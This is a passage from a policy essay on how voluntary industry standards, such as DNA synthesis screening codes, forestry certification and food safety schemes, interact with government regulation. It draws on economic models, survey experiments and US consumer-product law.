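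The guidance remained voluntary. The government first put real pressure behind screening in April 2024, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released a framework for federally funded researchers. According to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the HHS preparedness office (ASPR), a condition of their life sciences grants was that they could buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from suppliers that followed the framework. *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, a forum summary, adds that an earlier executive order on AI had called for the framework, and that suppliers had to attest that they screened orders and customers, kept records and reported suspicious orders.

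Tucker had proposed a very similar condition in 2010, and the National Institutes of Health had made the Asilomar precautions a condition of funding in the 1970s. The government can impose such a condition without a new statute, but it doesn't reach a company that sells only to privately funded customers.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research, which ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. EBRC's comment on the order, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025), stressed that screening standards need regular updates. The government missed its own deadline for the replacement by 15 months. In the meantime, companies had to prepare for rules that might soon be withdrawn. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2 October 2026) warned that a federal standard based on what a sequence does,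 rather than what it resembles, would take effect on 13 October. The government had promised guidance on how to apply the standard but hadn't issued any.

The replacement came on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy, NSTM-6, again applies to recipients of federal life sciences funding, who must buy from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, rather than just promise to behave well. It must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, the same period as in 2010.

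NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test whether suppliers and their software catch what they should. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, which gives universities a reason to watch what their laboratories buy.

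These penalties make NSTM-6 much stronger than any earlier federal text on the subject. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on coverage in the journal Science, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but pointed out that NIST must do a lot of work quickly with uncertain funding. The policy phases in over 340 days and takes full effect in October 2027, so nobody can yet say how well it works. A later president could revise it without Congress's approval.

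### Companies that want a law

Congress has two bills that would go further. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act on 29 January 2026, and Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* names the Democrat Amy Klobuchar as its co-sponsor. According to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. NIST would run a programme to test biosecurity tools, and the government would have to examine the gaps in its existing powers.

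The House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, lists it as bipartisan and before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Neither bill had become law when NTI reviewed them on 12 November. NTI wanted the sponsors to combine them and aim for a vote early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse then, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

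Companies that would have to obey such a law are among its supporters. An open letter, dated 3 June in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, reports in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) that leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed it, alongside scientists, security experts and the heads of several AI companies. Mint names Twist Bioscience and Ansa among the manufacturers. The signatories argued that a lack of knowledge has kept most people from making biological weapons, and that AI could weaken this barrier. They wanted Congress to act in its current session, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

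Gammack signed too. He wants one federal standard, in part because he thinks separate state laws, such as one proposed in California, would be hard to administer. He also insists on audits and penalties, arguing that a regulation without them is only a voluntary guideline.

These companies may sincerely fear an attack and still expect to profit from a law requiring screening, because they have already paid for screening systems and rivals without one would need to build or buy it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, among the main policy challenges. The danger would be greatest in the technical details, where a requirement to use a particular kind of software, for example, could protect its makers without making anyone safer. NIST's tests could reduce this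 risk if they measure whether a system catches dangerous orders and leave companies free to decide how to catch them.

Other governments are working on the same problem. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would impose binding duties on suppliers, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree to it before it becomes law. Hopkins also covers an effort in New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty. If foreign suppliers had to screen to sell in the United States, many might do so for economic reasons. Large tuna buyers changed fishing practices in other countries in a similar way, but here the government would control access to the market.

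### Did the private codes delay a law?

Twenty years after the federal advisory board recommended mandatory screening, Congress still hasn't passed a law requiring it. The private codes may have contributed to the delay by crowding out regulation.

The evidence from the early years doesn't support this explanation very well. According to Tucker, the working group chose voluntary guidelines because its members worried that binding rules would slow legitimate research and handicap American suppliers against foreign ones. They also thought the technology was changing too fast for a fixed rule. None of these reasons depended on a private code, and neither code was final until November 2009. But officials knew that many companies screened their orders, which may have made voluntary guidelines look safer.

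In its *Frequently Asked Questions* about the 2023 guidance, ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, says that it supports a voluntary approach and adds that companies "have acted responsibly" by already taking many of the recommended steps. ASPR is citing private conduct to defend a policy that binds nobody. But the previous sentence of the FAQ gives a different reason, which is that the government has no power under existing law over most trade in synthetic DNA and RNA, or over the machines that make them. Without that power, the agency would have to call its approach voluntary even if companies had behaved badly.

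Agencies' lack of authority is a good explanation for why they wrote guidance rather than rules. It doesn't explain why Congress didn't give them that authority, or why the government waited until 2024 to make screening a condition of its grants. OSTP didn't need a new statute to set that condition, and Tucker had published the idea 14 years earlier.

Low political attention seems the most likely explanation. No known attack had used DNA from a commercial supplier, and Blue Heron's early experience suggested that malicious customers were rare. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the history of American screening as "reactive steps" by government and private bodies. The recent steps fit that description. The 2024 framework followed from an order about AI, and the open letter of 2026 rested largely on fears about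 AI. Three weeks after the letter appeared, US senator Ossoff (2026) cited it when he wrote to the head of OSTP about the risks of synthetic DNA and RNA. Hopkins also credits bipartisan support, biosecurity-related incidents, and the industry's own wish for binding requirements.

Fear of driving business abroad probably mattered more at first than it does now. It was one of the working group's stated reasons, and Tucker warned that a framework confined to the United States would bring few security benefits. Yet large American manufacturers, which would lose the most if customers moved to foreign suppliers, now support a national law. They may expect other countries to adopt similar rules, or they may worry more about rivals that don't screen than about the cost of regulation.

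This evidence suggests that the private codes were at most a secondary cause of the delay. They gave officials a reason to feel comfortable with voluntary guidance, but officials had other reasons to choose it, and Congress was under little pressure to overrule them. A firmer answer would need evidence from a comparable country without a private code, or records of legislators who dropped a proposal because of the IGSC.

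The codes may also have made it easier to pass a law later. By 2026 several large companies had years of experience with screening, so they could tell Congress that it was practical. They had a commercial reason to want every competitor to screen too. A company that had never screened would have had more reason to oppose the bills.

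## How a private standard lowers the pressure for a law

People who want a safety law usually have to campaign for it. Residents near a factory, for example, must find one another, raise money and persuade legislators, and they may still lose. A private standard can make the campaign seem less worthwhile by removing some of the harm that the law would have prevented. In gene synthesis, other explanations for the missing law were at least as good, so that case provides little evidence of how strong this effect is. Economic models show when to expect the effect, and survey experiments give some idea of whether people respond that way.

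### The weakest standard that ends a campaign

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats a campaign for a law as a kind of market entry. Firms first decide how far to restrain themselves, and the public then decides whether to pay the cost of organising. If it does, both sides lobby over the law; otherwise, the public gets only the firms' voluntary restraint. Firms can foresee this decision, so they may restrain themselves just enough that a campaign isn't worth its cost.

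Suppose a hazard causes $100 million of harm, and a law would cut that to $40 million. A campaign for the law costs the public $20 million and succeeds half the time. With no private standard, a campaign lowers the expected harm to $70 million. Adding the cost of the campaign brings the total to $90 million, which is still less than $100 million, so the public campaigns.

Now suppose the firms adopt a standard that cuts the harm to $80 million. A campaign would lower the expected harm to $60 million, because there is an even chance that the law would pass or the standard would remain. Adding the campaign's $20 million cost brings the total to $80 million, the same as if the public did nothing. If the standard cuts the harm even slightly below $80 million, the campaign costs more than it is worth, and the firms have no political reason to go further.

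More generally, a campaign is worthwhile only if

p × (h − L) > c

where h is the harm under the private standard, L is the harm under the law, c is the cost of the campaign and p is its chance of success. Firms can therefore stop at any h just below L + c/p. If the campaign cost only $10 million, they would have to bring harm below $60 million. If it cost $40 million, nobody would campaign even without a standard, and the firms could do nothing.

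Maxwell and colleagues point out that firms deter the public from campaigning for a law by making the public better off, whereas an established company normally deters rivals by making entry less profitable for them. When harm falls from $100 million to $80 million, the public gains $20 million if it doesn't campaign. If it does campaign, it gains only $10 million on average, because half the time a law would have removed that $20 million of harm anyway.

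In the example, the public as a whole is better off, since it bears $80 million instead of an expected $90 million. But the entire gain comes from not paying for a campaign. The expected harm rises from $70 million to $80 million, and the public gives up an even chance of cutting the harm to $40 million. Anyone who would never have contributed to the campaign is therefore worse off.

Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which self-regulation is a Pareto improvement, making some people better off and nobody worse off, once the costs of influencing policy are included. The result is less reassuring when a small group pays for the campaign on everyone's behalf. If the campaigners suffer only 80 percent of the harm and ignore the rest, a standard that reduces harm to just below $90 million is enough to stop them from campaigning. The public then gains almost nothing on average from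 the private standard, even after counting the campaigners' savings.

Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory with data on toxic chemical releases in US states. They used membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, since campaigning should be easier in a state with many organised conservationists. Higher membership led firms to reduce their releases, as the theory predicts.

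This supports the claim that firms restrain themselves when a law looks more likely, but it doesn't show that their restraint prevented any laws. Membership is an imperfect proxy, because a state with many conservationists may also have stricter inspectors and more customers who would boycott a polluter.

### Bargaining with a regulator

In Maxwell and colleagues' model, the firms choose their standard alone. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Segerson and Miceli (1998) consider firms that must negotiate theirs with a regulator. If the talks fail, the legislature may impose a law. Both sides can gain from a deal because a voluntary agreement can give firms more flexibility in how they comply and reduce administrative costs (Segerson and Miceli 1997, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*).

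In the same example, suppose the law would cost firms $60 million, or $1 for each dollar of harm it prevents, and has a 50% chance of passing. Refusing to negotiate would then cost the firms $30 million on average. If the flexibility of a voluntary agreement lowers their cost to 75 cents per dollar of harm prevented, they would accept any agreement that prevents up to $40 million of harm. A regulator who cares only about harm would insist on preventing at least $30 million, the average result of leaving the matter to the legislature. The two sides should settle between those amounts, leaving $60 million to $70 million of harm.

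This is better for the public than the $80 million that firms would choose on their own, but the regulator's bargaining position depends on the threat of a law. If the legislature had only a one in ten chance of passing it, firms would agree to prevent no more than $8 million of harm. A regulator who wanted to avoid a long political fight might also accept less than the legislature would deliver on average. Segerson and Miceli conclude that voluntary agreements can be good or bad for the environment, depending on factors such as the strength of the threat and which side has more bargaining power.

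Both models treat an industry as a single firm. In practice, each company would prefer that its competitors pay for the standard that prevents a law. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, study this problem in a model where the government threatens an emissions tax unless the industry as a whole meets a target. They find that some firms still take part, even though others benefit without contributing.

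Suppose ten equal firms would each lose $6 million from the tax, and meeting the target would cost $20 million in total. Four firms could share that cost at $5 million each. If one of them left, the other three would each pay almost $7 million, so they would give up and everyone would face the tax. Each of the four therefore has a reason to stay. A fifth member could leave without endangering the agreement, so the group is unlikely to grow. Responsible Care had no such target, so no chemical company's contribution was decisive.

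*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models regulation, self-regulation and consumer boycotts together over time. It finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. A private standard can therefore hurt the public even if a law eventually follows, because the delay causes extra harm.

### Catastrophic harm and broken promises

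Higher stakes should, in principle, lead firms to write stricter standards. Suppose the harm in the original example were 100 times greater, at $10 billion without a law and $4 billion with one, but the campaign still cost $20 million. The campaign would then cost little compared with the harm it could prevent. To stop it, firms would have to bring harm below $4.04 billion, close to the level the law would achieve.

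That result depends on the public knowing the stakes. Suppose people think the expected harm is $100 million when it is really $10 billion. A standard that cuts harm by slightly more than a fifth is still enough to end the campaign, as before. The real expected harm falls only to about $8 billion, compared with $7 billion if the public had campaigned. By not campaigning, people save $20 million but face about $1 billion more in expected harm.

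This kind of mistake is more likely with rare disasters than with everyday pollution. Neighbours of a dirty factory can smell the smoke and count the hospital visits. A disaster that hasn't happened gives them no such evidence, and the firms may have the best information about how likely it is. The public may also have no chance to correct the mistake. If an ordinary standard proves too weak, people can start campaigning again after the first few injuries, but the first failure of a standard for pandemic pathogens could cause a pandemic.

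A private standard that firms don't keep can be worse than no standard. In the original example, the public would call off its campaign if it believed a promise to bring harm just below $80 million. If harm then stayed at $100 million, the public would be $10 million worse off than if it had ignored the promise and campaigned.

A sceptical public should demand a stronger promise. If people see only an even chance that firms will keep their word, firms must promise to cut harm below $60 million, because the average of $60 million and $100 million is $80 million. Credible inspections would therefore let firms end the campaign with a weaker promise. This is good for the public if the inspections make firms comply, but it also means a well-audited standard can be weak and still prevent a law.

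### How voters, activists and officials respond

The models assume that people compare the remaining harm with the cost of a campaign. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether people behave roughly this way. In experiments, they described firms' voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials and measured their support for stricter government rules.

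Modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that private standards give companies a limited source of political power besides lobbying. In an article for Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra suggests that the same strategy could work outside environmental policy. For instance, stock market circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply, might prevent a tax.

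These experiments are more useful than an ordinary opinion poll because they included activists and officials, and a campaign depends mainly on people willing to organise it and people who can act on it. But the activists came through Audubon, a bird conservation group, and may not represent people who campaign about other hazards. Participants also responded to a description of a programme, without exposure to opposing campaigners or months of news coverage. An official who expresses less interest in a rule on a survey might still vote for it after a scandal.

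A later Swiss study supports the basic result but suggests that credibility matters. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, surveyed 1,564 people around a national referendum on how Swiss firms should behave abroad. About 60 percent initially supported state intervention. Information about corporate self-regulation lowered that support, but substantially only when the voluntary initiative was credible. This fits the example above, in which people discount a promise they don't trust.

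More ambitious measures may also earn firms more goodwill. NRP 73's *Engaging in voluntary environmental action can be rewarding for firms*, a summary from a Swiss research programme, describes a survey of 6,726 people in Germany and the United States. Respondents were more willing to support a favourable political environment for a company if it had a good environmental record and made ambitious voluntary commitments. Firms that want lenient treatment may therefore have a reason to do more than the minimum.

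*Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) tested whether the public renews its demand for a law once someone exposes a weak standard. The study involved 2,112 Swiss adults. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second read about voluntary measures by supermarkets or car importers, and a third read the same material followed by an accusation of greenwashing, which means making misleading claims about environmental benefits. The supermarket version described a promise to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes, almost 5 percent of Swiss household plastic waste.

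The accusation made people think the firms' measures were less effective and made them less likely to believe that protecting the environment was compatible with company profits. But it changed their views on regulation only modestly. Kolcava suggests that many people already had firm opinions because both issues had received a lot of public attention. People on the political right, whose earlier views conflicted most with the accusation, were more likely to increase their support for government action.

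Kolcava concludes that short-term changes in public opinion are unlikely to restrain firms, and that petitions and organised campaigns remain important. If a private standard has already caused the campaigners to disband, exposing the standard as weak may have little political effect until someone pays to organise a new campaign.

These experiments all dealt with environmental or human rights issues already familiar to the public, and none concerned AI. People may react differently to a technical safety code for an unfamiliar technology. They might trust the experts who wrote it, or they might hear about the danger for the first time and want the government to act.

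Voluntary action can also affect how strictly the government enforces existing rules. In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to reduce their toxic emissions voluntarily. The agency called participation "enforcement neutral", meaning that a company's decision whether to join would not affect how strictly it enforced the rules against that company. But *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) found that participants received fewer inspections. A later EPA programme, Performance Track, openly offered rewards such as less frequent reporting and more flexible air permits. Both were government programmes, so they don't show that inspectors would reward companies in the same way for following a purely private standard.

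### A legal duty to rely on private standards

For most household goods, this political effect is also written into US law. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency responsible for these goods, can issue binding safety standards. But govinfo's *Title 15*, the official text of the statute, says that the Commission "shall rely upon voluntary consumer product safety standards" instead of issuing its own when compliance with the private standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and substantial compliance is likely.

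This goes further than the general federal policy, which lets an agency make a private standard binding. If a private standard meets both conditions, the Commission must leave it voluntary.

Congress created the Commission to provide "a necessary alternative to industry self regulation", according to the Commission's regulations, as reproduced by Chan Robles. The original 1972 law let outside groups offer to draft a mandatory standard for the Commission, usually within 150 days. In 1981 Congress replaced that procedure with the duty to rely on voluntary standards, and wrote the same duty into two related laws, on hazardous substances and flammable fabrics. The duty remains in PolicyRisk's *Title 15*, a copy of the code updated during the Congress that began in 2025.

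A private standard can also stop a rule that the Commission has already begun to write. When the Commission starts the process, it must invite people to submit existing standards. If one of them meets both conditions, the Commission must end the proceeding and announce in the Federal Register that it will rely on the private standard, according to govinfo. The standard must already exist, so an industry can't stop a rule merely by promising to write a standard. Even so, the invitation gives manufacturers a clear warning that they need an adequate standard soon.

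The legal test differs from the calculation in the economic model because the Commission considers whether the private standard is adequate, not whether a government rule would prevent more harm. If the Commission decided that a private standard cutting harm from $100 million to $80 million was adequate, and expected most firms to comply, it could not issue a rule to cut harm to $40 million. If it considered $80 million too high, the private standard would not block the rule, however expensive a campaign might be. The effect on the public therefore depends heavily on what the Commission considers adequate, and the statute sets no numerical threshold.

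It also gives no percentage for "substantial compliance", so a few dangerous products can fail to meet the private standard while the standard still blocks a rule. That may be tolerable for a household product that could injure one family, but substantial compliance would be a poor test for a technology with which a single careless supplier could cause a disaster.

Since 1990 the law has required the Commission to devise procedures for monitoring compliance with the private standards it relies on. If firms stop complying, the legal barrier to a government rule should disappear, though the Commission would still have to write the rule. A 2012 GAO review recommended that the Commission consider taking a more active part in developing voluntary standards to make them stronger, and the Commission supported the recommendation. Its staff have good reason to get involved early, because a barely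 adequate standard could prevent the agency from requiring anything better.

Congress later reversed the duty for durable nursery products such as cribs. Under a 2008 law, the Commission must assess the voluntary standards for these products and then issue mandatory ones that are substantially the same, or stricter if that would further reduce the risk of injury. The Commission had to start within a year and then cover at least two product categories every six months. It must also review the standards periodically to keep them at the highest feasible level of safety.

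A crib maker therefore can't avoid a government rule by helping to write an adequate private standard. It can still influence the rule, because the Commission's rule must be at least as strict as the private standard. Congress's instructions to the agency determine whether a private standard for a given product can prevent a law or become one.

### When a private standard makes a law more likely

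Firms that follow a private standard may want a law to make their competitors follow it too. Suppose compliance adds $3 to the cost of a $50 product, and eight of the ten manufacturers comply. The other two can charge less or keep the difference as profit. A law would remove that advantage at little cost to the eight, who already meet its requirements. DNA manufacturers that screen their orders are in a similar position, and several have asked Congress to make screening mandatory.

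This incentive is strongest when enough firms ignore the standard to threaten the sales of those that follow it. If every firm complies, a law offers them much less, although it might still stop firms from abandoning the standard later. High participation weakens demand for a law among firms as well as the public, and makes the Commission's test of substantial compliance easier to meet. A standard that only some firms follow leaves more reason to regulate and may create a group of companies that will lobby for a law.

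As with DNA screening, these firms may also hope that a law will burden their rivals. Their support shows that they can tolerate the law, but it is weak evidence that the law is strict enough.

Private action may also increase public support for a law by drawing attention to the problem. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports two studies of how people respond when companies change their practices. People might think that the private sector has solved the problem, or they might realise that it is serious enough to need regulation. The studies found that announcements of corporate changes could increase support for legislation, but the effect differed according to people's political views.

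That result appears to conflict with the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, but the studies asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about legislation requiring practices companies had already adopted, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about government rules much stricter than the voluntary programmes. People may take private action as evidence that a modest law is practical and also see less need for a severe one. If so, a private standard could make some law more likely but a strict law less likely.

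A written standard also saves legislators much of the drafting. In 1990 Congress passed a law to stop automatic garage doors from trapping people. For the technical requirements, it told manufacturers to meet the relevant parts of UL 325, a standard from Underwriters Laboratories last revised in May 1988. The requirement took effect less than two months after the law passed.

Congress also wanted a safety feature that UL 325 did not yet require, and gave Underwriters Laboratories until June 1992 to add one. If the organisation missed the deadline, the Commission had to start writing its own requirement and finish by the end of October. It had to stop if a suitable private revision arrived first. Later revisions would become law automatically unless the Commission objected within 30 days. The law was easier to write because a private standard already existed, and it put pressure on Underwriters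 Laboratories to improve that standard.

Congress used a similar method for portable fuel containers in 2008. It required their closures to meet the child-resistance rules in a 2005 ASTM standard and gave manufacturers six months to comply. Later revisions to the standard would also become binding unless the Commission objected within 60 days. Because ASTM had already settled the technical details, Congress could state the safety requirement in one sentence.

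## What public and private standard-setters learn from each other

Congress could borrow ASTM's text on fuel containers because manufacturers know things that legislators don't, such as what a safer cap costs, how long a factory needs to start making it, and whether a laboratory test gives consistent results. *Federal Agency Interaction with Private Standard-Setting Organizations in Health and Safety Regulation* (1978), better known as Recommendation 78-4, urges agencies to draw on private committees for this kind of expertise. It was issued by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures.

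Government has information about accidents, misuse and law that private committees can miss. Suppose one heater in every 100,000 starts a serious fire, and ten companies each sell 50,000 heaters a year. Each company would hear of about one fire every two years and might blame the customer. An agency that collects reports on every brand would hear of about five a year and could look for a common cause. The Conference noted that some private committees had written standards without relevant accident and injury data. Government also has police and intelligence reports about people who want to misuse a product, and its lawyers know which requirements existing statutes allow.

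### How the information travels

Officials can bring accident data to a private committee by joining it. In the 2014 fiscal year, staff of the Consumer Product Safety Commission supported or monitored private standards work on 83 products (Pollitzer and House, 2015, *Final Rule to Amend 16 C.F.R. Part 1031*). The staff analyse how many people a product has injured and why, and they may also run laboratory tests or suggest wording for the standard.

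An agency that can't spare anyone to sit on a committee can still comment on the committee's drafts. The Conference advised agencies to review these drafts regularly and tell committees informally whether the proposals fit the agency's legal duties. Comments can change government drafts too, as they did when the US health department dropped the length cutoff from its DNA guidance.

Comments about cost are harder to trust, because firms can gain by exaggerating. The National Bureau of Standards (1980), the federal laboratory that later became NIST, proposed that agencies list the cost and benefit data they needed and that private committees concentrate on collecting it. Agencies would then help the committees circulate the data for comment, which would let outsiders challenge the figures.

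Standard-setters can learn from published texts they did not help write. According to a 1978 article in the Cato Institute's archives, staff at the newly created OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, searched for existing standards, made "quick and dirty" judgements about whether they would improve safety, and hastily edited them into regulations. Most of the standards came from industry committees or from the minimum requirements for government contractors. A Senate report had asked for rules that industry already knew. But the committees had written their standards for voluntary use, and OSHA's staff made them mandatory.

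Government guidance can also lower firms' ambitions. Maurer reports that after the US government published its draft DNA guidance in 2009, many executives argued that further private standards were unnecessary because their companies already did more than the government wanted. Internal discussions about new standards then largely stopped. His source is the head of one company, so other firms may have had different reasons.

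Officials can also learn from whether firms adopt a standard. Under Recommendation 78-4, an agency may leave an adequate standard voluntary if most of the industry follows it. If firms don't follow it, or the industry is too scattered for anyone to tell, the agency should make it binding.

### What a standards war reveals

Witnesses at legislative hearings usually say that a proposed safety rule costs too much, and legislators have trouble checking this because the witnesses control the accounts. Maurer, drawing on the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, argues that a standards war can settle the question better. If one firm already meets the stricter standard and stays in business, its rivals can't easily claim that nobody can afford it. He applies this argument to the DNA companies' dispute over human screening, in which he took part. In The Regulatory Review, he applies it to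 claims that a standard "will drive jobs overseas".

Maurer also thinks standards wars discourage vague promises. A standards body has to put its proposal into practice during the contest, so firms can see what it requires before they commit, whereas a politician can campaign on an ambiguous platform and work out the details after winning.

One firm's success is weaker evidence than Maurer suggests, though. Suppose a screening system costs $200,000 a year regardless of sales. That is 1 percent of revenue for a firm with sales of $20 million, but 10 percent for a firm with sales of $2 million. The larger firm will probably adopt the system first. If officials assume its costs are typical and require every firm to use the system, they could put the smaller firm out of business.

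The evidence is also stronger than it looks in another way, because a firm that adopts a strict standard early bears a cost that its competitors avoid. If it survives, it should find the standard easier to afford once the law requires it of everyone. The exception is a firm whose customers pay extra for safer products, because it may lose that premium when every product has to be equally safe.

When firms adopt a private standard, officials also learn much more about its costs than about its benefits. If a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, an industry has about an 82 percent chance of getting through a decade without one, even if its standard does nothing. Officials can learn that firms can afford the standard, but need tests or inspections to find out whether it works.

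Maurer concludes that governments should let private and public efforts run in parallel for as long as possible, because the private effort produces information that the public one can use. Firms may stop cooperating sooner if a law looks certain. But firms that worry about a deadlocked or inadequate government have more reason to continue, especially if they have already done most of the work.

### The rival forestry standards

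After governments failed in 1992 to agree on a treaty to protect forests, environmental groups turned to private certification. Their scheme, the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), gave timber suppliers a permanent minority of the votes. Producers responded with their own schemes. In the United States, the industry's national association created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which later joined an international network, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). When Maurer wrote in 2017, about 10 percent of the world's forests met at least one of the standards, and PEFC covered twice as much forest as FSC.

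FSC and the industry schemes each needed both landowners and buyers. FSC had to attract landowners who found its rules expensive, and the industry schemes had to satisfy buyers who worried about the environment. In 2002, for example, SFI added certification by outside auditors. Maurer argues that this competition has steadily narrowed the differences between the standards.

Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott's *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (2020) compared the US versions of FSC and SFI on 48 social and environmental issues from 2008 to 2016. The two standards covered a similar range of issues throughout. Both added specific, mandatory requirements, but FSC added them faster, so the gap between FSC and SFI widened.

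FSC's new requirements were also more likely to cost firms money, while many of SFI's may have benefited them. Both standards covered the rights of Indigenous peoples, but SFI asked for a written policy acknowledging a commitment to respect those rights, whereas FSC required Indigenous peoples' free, prior and informed consent. A legislator who compared only the headings could mistake the weaker standard for an equivalent one.

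These findings don't necessarily contradict Maurer. He relies on research published in 2008, so the standards may have converged before then and moved apart afterwards. It is also hard to know when one standard has influenced another. The two standards both began to regulate carbon emissions in 2010, but Judge-Lord and colleagues couldn't tell whether one had reacted to the other or both had responded to something else.

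Forestry only partly supports the argument about affordability. FSC's survival shows that some landowners can meet strict rules. But Maurer roughly estimates that compliance can cost up to 10 percent of revenue, and industry-backed schemes cover far more forest. Many landowners may have found FSC too expensive, or preferred a cheaper label.

Industry observers told researchers that the conflict between the schemes also used up money that could have brought new forests under the standards. Dovetail Partners' *Forest Certification Update 2021* (2021) recalls an earlier warning that certification can do less for forests when marketing campaigns force consumers to choose between schemes. Kadam (2022) found it still unclear whether the differences between the standards affected environmental outcomes. Policymakers could therefore learn a good deal from this conflict about what landowners will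 accept, but much less about which rules protect forests.

### Why suppliers keep quiet

European supermarkets imposed strict food safety standards on their suppliers after the mad cow disease scandals of the mid-1990s. The supermarkets knew fairly little about which measures were practical or efficient. Their suppliers knew more, but Maurer reports that they were reluctant to share information that the supermarkets could use to demand further concessions.

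Economists call a closely related problem the ratchet effect: firms hold back or hide what they can do because regulators will require whatever they show is possible. In the 1950s, Joseph Berliner described the problem among Soviet factory managers. If a factory beat its production target, planners raised the target for the following year. Martin Weitzman gave the idea its classic mathematical form in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980).

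Suppose a food company can halve contamination at a cost of $60,000 a year, and customers pay it an extra $90,000 a year for beating the legal limit. It gains $30,000 in the first year. If the regulator notices and makes the lower level compulsory in the second year, the company loses its premium but still has to pay the $60,000. Over the two years it loses $30,000, so it would have done better not to reduce the contamination.

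In a simple version of Weitzman's model, a manager earns a bonus b for each unit above the target. Each year the target moves a fraction λ of the way towards the previous year's result. If the interest rate is r, an extra unit this year is worth only

b × r / (r + λ)

after the manager subtracts the bonuses that the higher target will cost later. With a $60 bonus, an interest rate of 10 percent and a target that closes half the gap each year, the extra unit is worth $10. The manager will therefore ignore any improvement that costs more than $10, even though the planners offer $60 for it.

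The ratchet effect is easy to confuse with "ratchet up", a phrase from forestry research. In *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*, Cashore, Auld and colleagues (2007) use the phrase to mean that standards rise over time. The ratchet effect can prevent this, because firms that expect stricter standards have a reason to hide their progress.

The supermarkets reassured suppliers in several ways. They announced targets years ahead, and suppliers that upgraded were more likely to win contracts whether or not they met the deadline. A target fixed in advance doesn't rise because one supplier reveals that it can do better. In the example above, the company would gain $60,000 from cutting contamination if the regulator promised to keep the limit unchanged for both years. But consumers have to wait longer for a rule that everyone must follow.

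Retailers also gave suppliers votes. Two of the main private food bodies, Global Gap and the Global Food Safety Initiative, opened their membership to suppliers, who eventually had roughly as much power as retailers. A supplier could then explain what was possible and still vote against a demand it considered excessive. Votes make it safer for suppliers to share this information, but suppliers can also use them to block requirements that consumers need.

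Competition between food standards also spread information, since improvements to one often appeared in the others. As in forestry, though, competing standards were slow to disappear. By 2003 retailers had created separate harmonised standards for Britain, for Germany and France, and for the United States. Thirteen large retailers tried to replace all three with Global Gap in 2004, but the three remained in use alongside it. The Global Food Safety Initiative took the more practical approach of certifying which standards were acceptable. By 2006 it had approved all four, which together covered about 65 percent of the world's retail food sales.

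Maurer, citing research by Doris Fuchs and Agni Kalfagianni, says these private standards were strong enough to persuade the European Union that it did not need formal regulation. But the EU adopted a general food law in 2002 and new hygiene regulations in 2004, so the supermarkets did not replace public food law, though they may have persuaded officials not to add further rules. If officials did hold back, they were relying on bodies in which suppliers could moderate any new demand.

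The ratchet effect should be weaker when a new rule hurts a firm's competitors more than the firm itself, as with DNA manufacturers that already screen their orders. But these manufacturers have less reason to reveal a better method they don't yet use, since a law might force them to pay for it too.

### Antitrust law and secrets

US antitrust law limits what competitors can do together, because they could use a meeting about the cost of a safety measure to fix prices. During the Great Depression, garment manufacturers set up government-like bodies to punish small shops for breaches of "business ethics". In 1941 the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, banned such "extra-judicial tribunals". According to Maurer, nobody believes the court meant to outlaw every private standard, but "extra-judicial tribunals" still has no clear definition. He argues that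 this uncertainty deters large buyers who might otherwise support private standards.

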